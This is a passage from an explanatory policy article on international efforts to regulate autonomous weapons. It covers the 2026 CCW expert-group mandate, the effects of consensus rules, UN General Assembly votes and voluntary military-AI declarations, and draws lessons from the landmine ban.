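- **The United States** says that the law of war already governs these weapons. It wants experts to work out in more detail how that law applies.
- **India** does not want rules that impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and points out that states face different threats.
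- **Turkey** does not accept that the experts' text states customary law, which would bind every country. It also put on record that nothing in the text obliges a state to share source code or training data.

France's position is less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* lists France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. But Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that both were among 42 states that said in 2025 that the draft was ready for negotiation. In November, France was promoting a mixture of binding and voluntary rules. Antena 3 also lists China among the states that supported a protocol or were ready to. China risked little by this while Russia was blocking a protocol, and one based on China's own five criteria would hardly restrict it.

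Delegates reached a compromise at about 4.30 am on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, working by consensus through 2027 and 2028. In 2028 it will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to A News. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The parties did not rule one out, but they have not committed to one.

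### What consensus does to a text

Any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 72 per cent (1 − 0.99^128). In practice the same few governments object repeatedly, and they have a bargaining advantage because a state that wants no new rules gets what it wants if the talks fail. States that want rules therefore have to keep making concessions, and having 127 of them rather than 70 makes little difference. Deadlines make this worse. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the September text at the last minute, when the others had to accept them or lose three years of work.

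In 2003, the parties to the convention adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions, which deals mainly with clearing them up after a war. Antena 3's report that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years is therefore slightly unfair.

Requiring consensus presumably helps keep the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel in the convention, because nobody can outvote them there. A definition these states accept means more than one adopted by 100 states without such weapons. For this reason, South Africa warned against moving the talks elsewhere, even though it wants a treaty.

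The UN General Assembly can act by majority. In November 2023, 164 states voted in committee for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). In the same committee, 156 states voted in favour in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. The United States voted in favour in 2023 but against in 2025. These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly could open treaty negotiations that no single state could veto. Stop Killer Robots suspected in 2023 that the convention's parties had given their experts a long mandate partly to keep the subject out of the Assembly. The new mandate may have the same effect until 2028, because governments can say talks are under way.

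### Declarations that states can simply sign

Two voluntary schemes cover military AI more broadly. Under one, the American Political Declaration of February 2023, endorsing states agree to test military AI throughout its life and to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments address loss of control more directly than much of the Geneva text, but the declaration provides for no inspections or penalties.

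In the same month, the Netherlands and South Korea started the other scheme, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a document for governments to endorse.

| Document | Countries endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 60 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
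| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No | No |

A voluntary document needs no consensus, so one government cannot weaken it for everybody else. But a government that would have used a veto in Geneva can decline to sign. China endorsed only the first and most general of the REAIM documents. By 2026, neither China nor the United States would endorse the latest one, although the United States has not withdrawn its endorsement of the earlier ones. The loss of American support is especially damaging because the United States had led the push for voluntary commitments as an alternative to a treaty.

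The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) argues that states may be missing an opportunity to align their talks on autonomous weapons with these wider discussions of military AI. Aligning them could help with testing and training, since software that recommends targets to a person can have the same faults as software that attacks targets on its own.

### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty can point out that the worst uses of autonomous weapons, such as attacks on civilian petrol stations, are already illegal, and a state that breaks existing law may well violate a new treaty too.

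Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, replies that criminal law generally requires intent, so commanders who send a drone where nobody can observe it are unlikely to face prosecution if it kills people in a way they did not foresee. He also objects that the September text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these weapons. His argument about intent is persuasive for unforeseeable deaths, but less so for his own example, Zaporizhzhia, where the danger to bystanders was obvious.

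A better argument for specific rules is that investigators could prove violations more easily. To show that an attack was disproportionate, a prosecutor needs the attacker's plans. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that nobody can deactivate remotely, a drone with no receiver would itself be evidence of a violation. If the treaty allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, code that listed propane tanks as targets would also be evidence. Ukraine says it has found both kinds of evidence in Russian drones. Investigators would still miss many violations under such rules, but they would catch some that they miss under general principles.

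Another objection is that a treaty would restrain only careful states. How serious this is depends largely on the treaty's terms. Careful armies already test their weapons and train their crews, so requiring this would change little for them. But a ban on weapons choosing targets without a radio link could put them at a serious disadvantage against an enemy with good jammers. Ukraine faces such an enemy, yet Antena 3 lists it among the states that supported or were open to a protocol. Ukraine may think it would gain more from restrictions on Russian drones than it would lose from restrictions on its own, or it may expect Russia to prevent any agreement.

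### The landmine precedent

Supporters of a treaty often argue that it would set a norm even without the major powers. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines is the best test of this argument, because it followed a similar failure. In 1996 the parties to the CCW could agree only on partial restrictions. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and they signed a complete ban about 14 months later. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

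More than 160 states did join, and together destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Legal trade in these mines almost stopped. The campaign's annual *Landmine Monitor* recorded about 9,000 deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999, and roughly 3,500 in 2013. Mine clearance and the end of several wars explain part of that fall. The United States stayed outside the treaty but made almost no use of anti-personnel mines for decades. It had stopped exporting them in 1992, so the treaty can't have been the original cause of its restraint.

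The norm has done much worse under military pressure. Russia, which never accepted the ban, has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and recorded casualties worldwide were back above 6,000 in 2024. That year the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty. ThePrint connects their withdrawals with Russian threats.

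Both sides can claim support from the landmine treaty. For about 25 years it changed what most states made, sold and stored, and that probably saved thousands of lives. But it did not restrain Russia, and some of the most law-abiding parties withdrew when they expected to have to fight Russia.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be less effective than the ban on anti-personnel mines. Inspectors can watch a state blow up its mines, but they can't easily check its software. By the 1990s many officers also thought anti-personnel mines had limited military value, whereas jamming is making self-targeting drones more valuable. A norm would be most likely to work against weapons designed to hunt people, which many governments already find repugnant, and against exports by companies that care about their reputation.

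Only states can join the treaties or endorse the declarations, so any new obligations these instruments placed on armed groups would be ones the groups had not agreed to. Under the December draft, states were to suppress violations on territory under their jurisdiction, but a government can do little to suppress them where a militia holds the territory. Controls on transfers would help more, but they also have limits. The landmine ban left fewer factory-made mines for armed groups to buy or steal, and many groups made their own instead.
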